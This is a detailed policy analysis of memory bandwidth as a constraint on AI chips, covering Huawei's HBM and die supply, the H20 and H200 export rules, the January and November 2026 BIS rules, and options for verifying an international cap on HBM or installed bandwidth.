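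Processor supply has also depended on foreign stock. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that these were enough for 800,000 of the older 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. The total of 1.85 million chips is similar to the number the HBM stockpile could supply, so in 2024 and 2025 Huawei was drawing on reserves of both dies and HBM. A teardown by the analysis firm TechInsights found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C. Notebookcheck's summary of this work named both dies and HBM as bottlenecks that would hold the 910C to about a million units in 2026.

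Bloomberg's sources described a smaller plan, of 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. SMIC may have been unable to make more dies, but Huawei would also have had no reason to order more if it was short of memory.

The 950PR is better evidence. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei found processors for 750,000 extra chips once it had another kind of memory to pair with them, which it could not have done if SMIC had already been making every die it could. But Huawei also shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres for the 950 series, probably to improve yield, according to Epoch AI. That suggests good processor dies were not plentiful either. Memory was probably the tighter limit in 2026, with processor supply nearly as tight.

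That does not make memory the main reason Huawei trails NVIDIA. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers could supply to Huawei, and expects that gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028. Over the same period, it expects NVIDIA's lead in arithmetic performance per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 to 9 times, because SMIC cannot match TSMC's processes. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its computing output would reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

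For Chinese AI developers, imported chips may matter more than either of Huawei's constraints. NVIDIA's chips come with memory attached, so each one a developer buys adds bandwidth without using a stack from China's own supply. These include the H200s that the United States now allows under conditions. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware.

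### What evidence would settle the question

A count of unpackaged processor dies and HBM stacks would be the most useful evidence of which one limits production. If HBM is the limit, finished dies should pile up at Huawei or SMIC while memory goes into packages as soon as it arrives; if processors are, the stacks should pile up instead. Patel and colleagues forecast that in 2025 SMIC would make dies for more 910Cs than Huawei could complete. Neither company publishes these inventories by product, but teardowns could give a partial answer by dating the dies and identifying the memory inside the 950DT, as TechInsights did for the 910C.

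Changes over time would also help show whether memory or SMIC's output is the constraint. If it is memory, Huawei's output of 950DTs should rise almost in step with CXMT's HBM output. If it is SMIC's output, the extra 950DTs would replace 950PRs, and the combined number of chips would hardly change. CXMT now has to publish accounts, so growth in its HBM sales should eventually appear in a company filing.

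Huawei raised the quoted price of the 950DT by 20 to 50% within two months in 2026, to more than 250,000 yuan, and Cambricon raised the price of its next chip by 20 to 30%, according to Reuters' sources. HBM was short worldwide, so some of that increase would have happened without the export control. The gap between HBM prices in China and abroad is a better measure of the control's effect. If grey-market stacks continue to cost several times the price abroad, the control is still making memory scarce in China. If the gap closes while Ascend chips remain scarce, the shortage is probably in processors or packaging.

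## The H20 and H200 chips: when export rules began to count bandwidth

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market after BIS tightened its chip thresholds in October 2023. NVIDIA had to cut the chip's arithmetic speed to stay under them, but the rules did not require it to cut the memory. The table compares the H20 with the H100 and with the H200, which is essentially an H100 with newer memory. Speeds and ridge points are for 16-bit numbers.

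| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Ridge point (operations per byte) | 295 | 37 | 206 |

The H20 had a ridge point of 74 in the batch-of-64 case study in the section on generating text because that figure is for 8-bit operations, at which the chip's peak speed doubles to 296 trillion FLOP/s.

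### How the H20 stayed under the thresholds

The lower paragraph of the export entry, 3A090.b, starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a performance density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 2,368, just below the first threshold. If its die is the size of the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9, which is below the 3.2 required for the second.

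The H20 has less compute than the H100 but more memory and memory bandwidth. Its 96 GB and about 4 terabytes per second match what six of the H100's 16 GB HBM stacks would provide, one more stack than the H100 has. The December 2024 export control on HBM did not cover stacks inside a finished chip.

In April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than 1.3 million H20s on order, worth over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. That many H20s equal about 194,000 H100s by TPP, but about 1.55 million by memory bandwidth. At six stacks each, they would also have brought 7.8 million HBM stacks into China, more than half as many as Chinese companies stockpiled before the control took effect.

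### Was the H20 20% faster than the H100?

IFP wrote that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, and used this to argue for blocking the sales. *Ban the H20*, Somala's guest post on the ChinaTalk newsletter, was more careful, claiming 20% higher peak tokens per second and 25% less time between tokens at low batch sizes. SemiAnalysis had estimated an advantage of more than 20% in November 2023, before the H20 went on sale, so the figure probably began as a calculation from specifications and not as a test of the chip.

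It follows from the specifications, because decode speed rises in proportion to bandwidth when memory is the limit, and 4.0 divided by 3.35 is 1.19. The 25% figure is harder to explain, because 19% more bandwidth shortens the wait between tokens by only 16%.

The low batch size matters more than the exact percentage. The next table shows the earlier Qwen3-32B example on all three chips, calculated with the roofline rule and 16-bit numbers. The first four rows give total tokens per second.

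| Job | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, one conversation of 8,000 tokens | 51 | 61 | 73 |
| Decode, eight conversations of 8,000 tokens | 335 | 400 | 480 |
| Decode, as many 8,000-token conversations as fit | 335 (8 fit) | 667 (16 fit) | 1,300 (38 fit) |
| Decode, 120 conversations of 500 tokens | 5,000 | 2,300 | 7,200 |
| Prefill of one 8,000-token prompt, in seconds | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

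The H20's advantage is larger than 20% in long conversations. Its extra 16 GB of memory holds eight more caches, so a full H20 writes twice as many tokens per second as a full H100.

Short conversations favour the H100 because their caches are small enough for a large batch. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 40 conversations. The H100 overtakes it at about 48 and is more than twice as fast at 120. *Ban the H20* makes the related point that DeepSeek's latent attention shrinks the cache, which pushes short and medium-length conversations towards the arithmetic limit, where chips like the H100 are faster.

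The H100 is also nearly seven times as fast at prefill, so the better chip for a whole request depends on the length of the answer. Suppose every prompt is 8,000 tokens and one chip does both prefill and decode, with as many conversations in memory as it can hold. Ignoring the growth of the cache, the H20 then needs less chip time per request only if the answer is longer than about 2,000 tokens. A chatbot that summarises documents in 500 tokens would need about twice as much time on an H20 as on an H100, while a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens before it replies would need less time on the H20. An operator who runs prefill and decode on separate servers can avoid the H20's slow prefill by using H20s only for decode.

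Pre-training would take nearly seven times as long on H20s as on the same number of H100s. IFP accepted that the H20 was not particularly fast for training, but objected to the sales because developers now use inference to make synthetic training data, run reinforcement learning and let finished models reason for longer.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

IFP thought the government could stop the order under an existing rule, which bars chips like the H20 from going to China for use in a supercomputer. The regulations define a supercomputer by its total arithmetic speed. IFP calculated that a site could hold about 2,700 H20s before it met that definition, so the three buyers would have needed nearly 500 separate data centres to comply. Tencent had reported using H20s to train a large model, which IFP took as a sign that it had already built a cluster above the limit.

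Shortly after IFP published this, NVIDIA disclosed in a filing with the US securities regulator that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The company said the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips), or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. NVIDIA expected to write off up to $5.5 billion.

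The H20 had the memory bandwidth of an unrestricted top-end chip but a fraction of the arithmetic performance. To cover it, an export requirement based on arithmetic would have had to be set low enough to include ordinary graphics cards. Bandwidth distinguished the H20 from those cards. But NVIDIA received the requirement as an individual notice, and the published thresholds were still based only on arithmetic.

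The ban was short. In July 2025 the administration told NVIDIA that it would grant licences for the H20, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later agreed to give the government 15% of NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips sold in China (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*). By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. NVIDIA reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter ending in October 2025.

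### The two-part test of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned this into a rule on 13 January 2026, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Until then, BIS had presumed it would deny a licence for any chip in entry 3A090 going to China. Under the new rule, BIS reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB per second. BIS still presumes denial for a chip that fails either test.

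The next table applies the test to three real chips and two invented ones. The TPP figures for the real chips come from The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). AMD's MI325X is the H200's closest competitor, and the B200 belongs to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation.

| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Passes the TPP test | Passes the bandwidth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
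| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | yes | yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | yes | yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | no | no |
| Invented: H200 arithmetic, B200 memory | 15,832 | 8,000 | yes | no |
| Invented: B200 arithmetic, H200 memory | 36,000 | 4,800 | no | yes |

The hypothetical chips show why BIS needed both limits. The first could decode up to 67% faster than an H200 without a higher TPP score. NVIDIA could have built something like it by repeating the H20 design with Blackwell parts. The second would decode no faster than an H200 but could run prefill and pre-training up to 2.3 times as fast.

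The bandwidth limit makes no difference for the three real chips, because each one either passes both tests or fails both. The TPP limit is only 81 points above the MI325X, so BIS seems to have set it to fit the chips it wanted to allow. The bandwidth limit is a precaution against future designs. It is looser than the April 2025 requirement, which started at the H20's 4,000 GB per second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined total DRAM bandwidth to include every path between the chip and its DRAM, whether the memory is HBM in the same package or graphics memory on the circuit board. A designer therefore cannot get under the limit by replacing HBM with many GDDR7 chips. The definition excludes DRAM that the chip reaches over its links to other devices, provided the exporter counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must report interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity,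 but the test limits neither. A chip that drew much of its data from a shared pool of memory elsewhere in the server could therefore pass with more usable bandwidth than the test counts.

### The limit on volume and the other conditions

The exporter must also show that the quantity going to China and Macau is no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The introduction to the rule describes this as a share of the product shipped, while the regulation measures it in aggregate TPP, the sum of all the chips' TPP. For a single chip model the two measures give the same result, because every chip has the same TPP.

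Limiting exports to half of a chip's American sales also rules out another chip like the H20, because a chip made only for China has no American sales. BIS separately says that the policy covers chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

IAPS, drawing on work by the Center for a New American Security, estimated that the limit was about 900,000 H200-equivalents in January 2026 and would grow by about 150,000 a quarter at first. IAPS equated the January limit to about two years of Chinese chip production. At the production rates it cites, between 227,000 and 606,000 chips of the H100's generation a year, the limit would equal one and a half to four years of production.

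The 900,000 H200s would have a combined memory bandwidth of about 4.3 million terabytes per second. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's 2026 output add up to about 3.9 million, so by this measure the H200s equal a little over one year of Ascend production. A comparison based on TPP makes the same shipment look larger, because Chinese chips are closer to NVIDIA's in bandwidth than in arithmetic.

The remaining conditions concern supply, security and checking:

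- The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- The buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter gives BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other countries.
- An independent laboratory in the United States confirms the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity before each shipment leaves. It may test a sample of its own choosing.

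IAPS doubts that BIS can enforce most of this. The agency cannot see chip factories' order books, and once hundreds of thousands of chips are in China, threatening to withhold the next batch has little effect. The laboratory test is the most enforceable condition because it happens in the United States. Since the chips must enter the country for testing, the government can also charge a 25% import tariff on them before they go on to China.

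### What has reached China

NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. The company did not say how much of this came from the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). IAPS's estimate of the tariff revenue implies a price of about $30,000 per H200, so $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000.

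Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $30,000 a chip, the Hong Kong stock would be worth about $18 billion, far more than NVIDIA's Chinese sales for the quarter. Either NVIDIA booked most of the Hong Kong sales at other times or under other headings, or the 600,000 figure is too high.

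Beijing's own restrictions reflect the difference between arithmetic speed and bandwidth. In July The Information reported that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference. This split makes sense for a country whose best chips come close to the H200 in bandwidth but not in arithmetic speed. Huawei's 950DT has 4.0 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with the H200's 4.8.

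Scarcity has pushed up prices. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (over $110,000 per chip) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier.

On 17 November NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason. Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before, while his contacts in China were under scrutiny. In its forecast for the following quarter, NVIDIA (2026) assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

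Chinese companies have meanwhile turned to weaker products. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Even if each card had a bandwidth of only 1 terabyte per second, the order would add more than three quarters as much memory bandwidth as Epoch AI estimates for all of Huawei's 2026 chips. The cards would be harder to use for large models because operators would have to split each model across many cards.

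### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies can also rent time on chips abroad. The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that gives these companies access to more than 12 million TPP, whether at one site or across several that work as one pool. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the total includes all the advanced chips and listed equipment in the group.

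As the law firms describe it, the rest of the rule does not use memory as a criterion either. Suppliers who ship to American-owned data centres in five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion must file monthly reports listing each product's name, TPP and quantity. The reports have no field for memory, though an official could look up the bandwidth from the product name.

BIS also announced a broader reading of an older control, saying exporters have needed a licence since 2023 if a company from one of the listed countries is a data centre's main remote user. Holland & Knight quotes the test as more than 50% of "total compute", again a measure of arithmetic.

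How much bandwidth a TPP limit lets through depends on the ridge point of the chips behind it:

bandwidth allowed in TB/s = TPP limit ÷ (16 × ridge point at 16-bit precision)

A chip with a lower ridge point has more bandwidth for the same score. The table shows the largest number of each chip that stays within 12 million TPP. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second.

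| Chip | Chips within the limit | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| B300 | 222 | 1,780 |
| H100 | 757 | 2,540 |
| B200 | 333 | 2,660 |
| MI325X | 573 | 3,440 |
| H200 | 757 | 3,630 |

Chinese customers can thus rent twice as much bandwidth on H200s as on B300s before anyone needs a licence. The H200's advantage over the H100 is larger in output than in bandwidth, because the H200 also holds more conversations in memory. With 8,000-token conversations on Qwen3-32B, 757 H100s could generate at most about 250,000 tokens per second, and 757 H200s about 990,000.

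The H20 is missing from the table because it falls below the thresholds of entry 3A090, so its TPP does not count towards the total. If it did count, about 5,070 H20s would fit under the limit, with a combined bandwidth of about 20,000 terabytes per second.

Two other features of the rule matter more for now than its lack of a memory measure. According to The National Law Review, the rule does not reach data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not been exported. Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and it supported a bill to let it regulate this. WilmerHale notes that Congress has not passed the bill.

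### The case for bandwidth thresholds

IFP's main argument is that the old thresholds came from a time when training mattered and inference did not. It offered BIS two ways to update them. One was to control any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that would itself need a licence if sold separately. That would close the gap left by the December 2024 rule and reuse its definitions, but it would also cover almost every AI chip in a data centre, including the weakest. The other was to make memory bandwidth a third parameter beside TPP and performance density, with a threshold that BIS could change as chips improve. IFP meant this to tighten the rules, but when BIS adopted a bandwidth limit nine months later, it did so as a condition for loosening them.

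Somala also argues that old chips soon stop being useful for frontier training but remain useful for inference, where a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70% of the current generation's performance. NVIDIA's specifications support this, since the A100 of 2020 has 60% of the H100's memory bandwidth but less than a third of its arithmetic speed. A chip that China buys today will therefore keep generating tokens for years, and a delay in export controls weakens them more for inference chips than for training chips.

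Bandwidth is still an imperfect measure of what a chip can do. Both IFP and Somala put Huawei's 910C at about 60% of the H100's inference performance, although its bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second is 96% of the H100's. Software probably accounts for much of the gap, as it does for AMD's chips, and neither bandwidth nor TPP thresholds account for differences in software quality.

### NVIDIA's case against tighter limits

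Huang argued that keeping American chip makers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, defended the January rule on similar grounds, saying that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". On this view, Chinese developers who buy NVIDIA's chips keep writing software for them, and blocking those sales would send money to Huawei and give programmers a reason to learn its tools.

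Beijing's actions somewhat support this. It would have little reason to leave 600,000 useful chips in Hong Kong unless it expected them to take business from Chinese chipmakers.

The argument is weaker for the next year or two, because Huawei already sells everything it can make. Blocking the H200 does not give Huawei more HBM, and while memory is the tighter limit, Huawei can still sell all its Ascend chips if the H200 is allowed in. An imported H200 therefore adds to China's total bandwidth and displaces very little. IFP also pointed out in 2025 that NVIDIA could sell every chip it made, so an H20 for China used factory capacity that could have gone to American buyers. The January rule's supply conditions respond to that objection, although BIS has to rely on the exporter's word for most of them.

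Once CXMT can make HBM in volume, Huawei will be able to make more chips to fill extra orders, and NVIDIA's argument will be stronger. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to substantially narrow the gap with NVIDIA's supply by 2028, so the best time to restrict bandwidth may be before then.

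## A cap on memory: what would be counted and what would escape

If the United States, China and other states agreed to limit memory as well as compute, the limits would apply to their own factories and data centres, which export controls do not reach. Each government would therefore need a way to check the others. The drafters would also have to decide what to count. They could limit the number of HBM stacks that factories produce, the memory bandwidth of each chip, or the total memory bandwidth or capacity installed in data centres.

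Published proposals offer little guidance on capping memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories, none of which is a cap on memory. Two of the eight proposals cap chip production, two restrict a chip's FLOP rate or numerical precision, and six track chips from the factory. Five include "bandwidth/latency restrictions", but the mention of latency suggests that these concern the links between chips.

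Proposals that mention memory treat it as something for inspectors to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten name the three main HBM makers among the few firms whose output an agreement could monitor. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. In their notes, they suggest monitoring HBM production and identifying AI chips by their large HBM capacity, but they set no limit on memory. If inspectors used TPP to convert other chips into H100-equivalents, an unmonitored site could hold 106 H20s, with about eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s.

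### HBM stacks produced

An inspector would count finished stacks as they leave the memory maker's final test, and again when they reach the plant that mounts them beside processors.

Very few companies would need inspecting, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, gives the largest of them about 57% of the market and puts the market's concentration index at 4,174. The index is the sum of the squared percentage shares, so a monopoly would score 10,000. If the three firms divide the whole market, these figures imply shares of 22% and 21% for the other two.

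Chinese makers hardly affect these numbers yet. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers could supply to Huawei, which implies a Chinese share of world supply of roughly 1%. It forecasts that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028, which would raise the Chinese share to about 6% if NVIDIA kept its present share of the market.

Most HBM also goes to a few buyers. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90% of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025, with NVIDIA alone at 69%, but only about 10% of advanced processor silicon. A cap on HBM stacks would therefore fall almost entirely on AI, whereas a cap on advanced processor wafers would also affect phones and PCs. The HBM figures are shares of spending, and the four companies buy much of the newest and most expensive memory, so their share of the stacks is probably lower. They took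 only about 66% of HBM in 2024. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to the December 2024 export control, which cut Chinese buying sharply.

HBM is also a separate product until packaging, which begins about eight weeks before the finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI. Chip designers must obtain the memory before then, so each stack appears in the records of both the memory maker and the packaging plant, and inspectors can compare the two. Packaging is even more concentrated than memory, since TSMC does roughly 90% of it.

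Inside the memory plant, inspectors could also watch the machines that make the vertical connections. According to SemiAnalysis, the industry measures HBM capacity by this step because it is most of the extra work needed to turn ordinary DRAM wafers into HBM wafers. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) already lists each maker's capacity for the step, with SK Hynix leading at 150,000. The industry normally counts this capacity in wafers per month. A maker that reported far fewer stacks than its wafers could yield would have to explain the difference.

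The easiest way to cheat would be to exaggerate losses. When packaging fails, the plant throws away the memory along with the processor. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99% of packages succeed in the mature version of TSMC's process, and fewer in the version that Blackwell chips use. A plant that took in a million HBM3E stacks could therefore plausibly report 50,000 of them as scrap. If those stacks were good, they could supply as much bandwidth as about 18,700 H100s. Honest plants would also exceed the 1% discrepancy that triggers a hold under the US licence exception, so inspectors would have to see the scrapped stacks themselves.

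For now, stockpiling is a more likely way around a cap than a secret HBM factory. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a new memory plant at $15–20 billion and the typical time to make it operational at several years. Samsung rushed 7 million HBM stacks to China before the US control took full effect. Epoch AI values them at about $1.4 billion, nearly a fifth of world HBM sales that quarter. A long gap between signing an agreement and the first count would invite the same rush.

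### Why the stacks need weights

A simple count of stacks would treat them all as equal, although newer generations are much faster. The table uses the maximum speeds and capacities from Ma and Patterson's comparison of HBM generations.

| Generation | Bandwidth of a million stacks (million TB/s) | Relative to HBM2E | Bandwidth per GiB of capacity (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 0.46 | 1.0 | 19 |
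| HBM3 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 34 |
| HBM3E | 1.25 | 2.7 | 26 |
| HBM4 | 2.05 | 4.4 | 32 |

Under an unweighted cap, a country could switch production from HBM2E to the same number of HBM4 stacks and more than quadruple its new bandwidth without breaking the agreement. Makers are moving to newer generations anyway, so the cap would allow more new bandwidth every year.

Weighting each stack by its bandwidth solves this, but the drafters would have to specify which bandwidth. The H100, for example, runs its stacks more slowly than the HBM3 standard allows. If the agreement used the speed in the finished product, a designer could declare a slow speed and raise it after the inspection. A safer figure would be the highest speed at which the stack passed the memory maker's tests, which the maker has to record to sell the part.

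### A bandwidth ceiling for each chip

A per-chip cap would resemble the bandwidth limit in the January 2026 US rule. An inspector would take sample chips from the packaging plant or a shipment and measure their memory bandwidth in a laboratory, as the rule already requires for exports to China. The inspector would not need to know how many chips exist.

That is also the main weakness, because 10,000 chips at 8 terabytes per second and about 16,700 chips at 4.8 terabytes per second have the same combined bandwidth. The developer with the slower chips has to split each model across more of them, which slows its answers somewhat. Ma and Patterson point out that chips sharing a model during decode exchange small messages very often, and a faster link does little to shorten the delay each exchange adds. A ceiling therefore makes it harder to produce very fast answers from large models, but it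 does not limit how many answers a country can produce in total.

A designer could use firmware, the software built into the chip, to slow the memory for the test, then send customers an update that restores its speed. Inspectors would therefore need to check the number and type of memory stacks as well as the measured speed. Designers could also exploit the definition of a chip. NVIDIA, for example, could sell the two halves of a Blackwell chip as separate packages joined by a fast link, each with half the bandwidth.

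Chips could in principle report their own memory use. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters that record memory accesses, and designers could add logic that enforces a maximum set by a licence. But NVIDIA built the counters for debugging, and software can reach them through firmware, so Ansari rates this approach as the weakest against a determined adversary. More secure on-chip meters would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

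### Total installed bandwidth

To enforce a limit on total bandwidth, inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips of each model and multiply each count by that model's bandwidth. No one has done this worldwide, but in March 2026 Epoch AI estimated from sales that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equal to about 21 million H100s, and that this total was growing 4.1 times a year. Epoch AI calls the figure a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models.

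The estimate shows which records an inspector would need. Epoch AI multiplied quarterly shipments from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei by each chip's bandwidth. NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI had to model the changeover between them from six pieces of public evidence, such as press reports on deliveries and Huang's statement that NVIDIA had sold 4 million Hopper chips. After testing how much the results depended on which version of each chip customers bought, it gave a range of 68 to 75 million terabytes per second. The difference of 7 million is nearly twice the total bandwidth of the Ascend chips that Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Epoch AI also counted chips when they shipped, so its estimate may include some that never went into service or have worn out.

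A registry that recorded only TPP would not show whether a site had H100s or the higher-bandwidth H200s, and an operator could exploit that ambiguity. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a registry of chip locations, and adding each chip's memory configuration would remove the ambiguity with little extra effort.

Hidden sites are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, traced only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific facilities. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and governments have better sources, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

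A site built for memory could probably have much more bandwidth and still stay below that limit. On these figures, an H100 needs about 1,000 watts, including its share of the building's power. Ma and Patterson put an HBM4 stack, which has about half the H100's bandwidth, at 40 watts. Most of the electricity goes to the processor and its surroundings, so chips with modest processors and a lot of memory would use less power for each byte they move.

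Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations need less compute, finding hidden sites becomes infeasible while new chips can still be tracked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar view because fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to make AI chips. Both arguments favour counting memory stacks at the factory over counting bandwidth in data centres.

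Growth makes it hard to set a fixed cap. Installed bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year, or doubles about every six months, so a cap at twice the present level would take effect in about six months, and the stock would quadruple during a year of negotiation. Because of this growth, chips less than a year old account for about three quarters of the total, so a production count begun a year ago would cover most of today's bandwidth. But once a cap slowed production, the uncounted older chips would remain a significant share of the total for much longer.

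More recent data suggest that a compute cap would not effectively limit the capacity to serve models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through many steps and uses tools, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while arithmetic capacity on 8-bit numbers had grown 2.6 times.

### Total installed capacity

Capacity is easier to verify than bandwidth. An inspector can fill a chip's memory with test data and see how much it holds, and no later update can make the dies hold more than their design allows. An operator could hide capacity by disabling part of it before the test, but checking the part numbers would usually reveal this.

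Within HBM, capacity is a fair guide to bandwidth. Over four generations, the ratio in the last column of the table above stays between 19 and 34 GB per second per gibibyte. Chips differ more than stacks do. The H100 has 42 GB per second for each gigabyte, while NVIDIA's B300, with 288 GB and 8 terabytes per second, has 28. A country that wanted the most output under a capacity cap would choose designs like the H100, which would give it about 50% more bandwidth than designs like the B300 for the same total capacity. It would lose little by doing so if it mostly served short conversations.

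The harder decision is whether to count ordinary DRAM. Under a capacity cap, a 64 GB module of ordinary server memory would count for more than a 48 GB stack of HBM4, despite being far slower. A cap on all DRAM would therefore mostly count ordinary memory. This would still be feasible, because four companies earn almost all the revenue. LaPedus's *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM* gives third-quarter 2025 shares of 34% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung, 26% for Micron and 5% for China's CXMT. But counting ordinary DRAM would hurt other industries. According to CSIS, data centres will use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, and trade associations for carmakers, medical device makers and retailers had already asked the US government to address the shortage in June 2026.

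### Designs that avoid HBM

A cap on HBM would give designers a reason to use alternatives. The table shows which of the main ones would count under each unit if drafters followed the current US definitions, which apply to DRAM.

| Design | HBM stacks | Ceiling per chip | Total bandwidth | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM on the processor | no | no | no | no |
| GDDR or LPDDR beside the processor | no | yes | yes | yes |
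| High-bandwidth flash | no | no | no | no |
| Processor in the base of an HBM stack | yes | yes, but each stack is a small chip under the ceiling | yes | yes |
| Custom DRAM stacked on a processor | no | yes | yes | yes |

### SRAM chips

SRAM-only processors returned in 2026, paired with HBM chips, after seeming like a dead end when Groq and Cerebras had to add external DRAM. 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026) reports that NVIDIA made a $20 billion licensing and hiring deal with Groq on 24 December 2025 and unveiled the first product from it, the Groq 3, in March 2026. By August, NVIDIA had its Groq 3 LPX system in full production. Amazon is pursuing a similar pairing of its Trainium 3 chips with Cerebras processors, according to daily.dev, a site that summarises technical news.

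According to daily.dev's summary of NVIDIA's technical description, each Groq 3 chip has only 500 MB of SRAM but reads it at 150 terabytes per second, and a rack holds 256 chips. The rack's total bandwidth is 38,400 terabytes per second, equal to about 11,500 H100s, but its 128 GB of memory is less than two H100s have. That is too little to hold the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 at two bytes per weight, and a model with a trillion weights needs several racks.

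Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA’s LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure* describes a system in which NVIDIA's ordinary processors read the KV caches from HBM and Groq chips do the feed-forward steps, which use most of a model's weights. A cap on HBM would still limit such a system, but less tightly.

In the Qwen3-32B example, the weights take up 64 of the H100's 80 GB, which leaves room for eight conversations of 8,000 tokens. If SRAM chips held all the weights, the HBM could hold 40 conversations. Reading the full 80 GB would still take 24 milliseconds, but each pass would produce 40 tokens instead of 8. Output from the same five HBM stacks could rise up to fivefold, from 335 to about 1,675 tokens per second. The real gain would be smaller, because the H100 would probably keep the weights for the attention steps, and this one model would need half a rack of Groq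 chips.

US rules cover these chips only because of their computing performance. The rack's 315 quadrillion FLOP/s works out to about 1,230 trillion per chip. If that figure is for 8-bit numbers, each chip's TPP is about 9,800, well above the 4,800 threshold. The December 2024 memory entry covers DRAM, so it does not apply to the chip's SRAM, and the chip's total DRAM bandwidth is close to zero. The Groq 3 would pass both numerical tests in the January 2026 rule, but it would fail the separate condition that a chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

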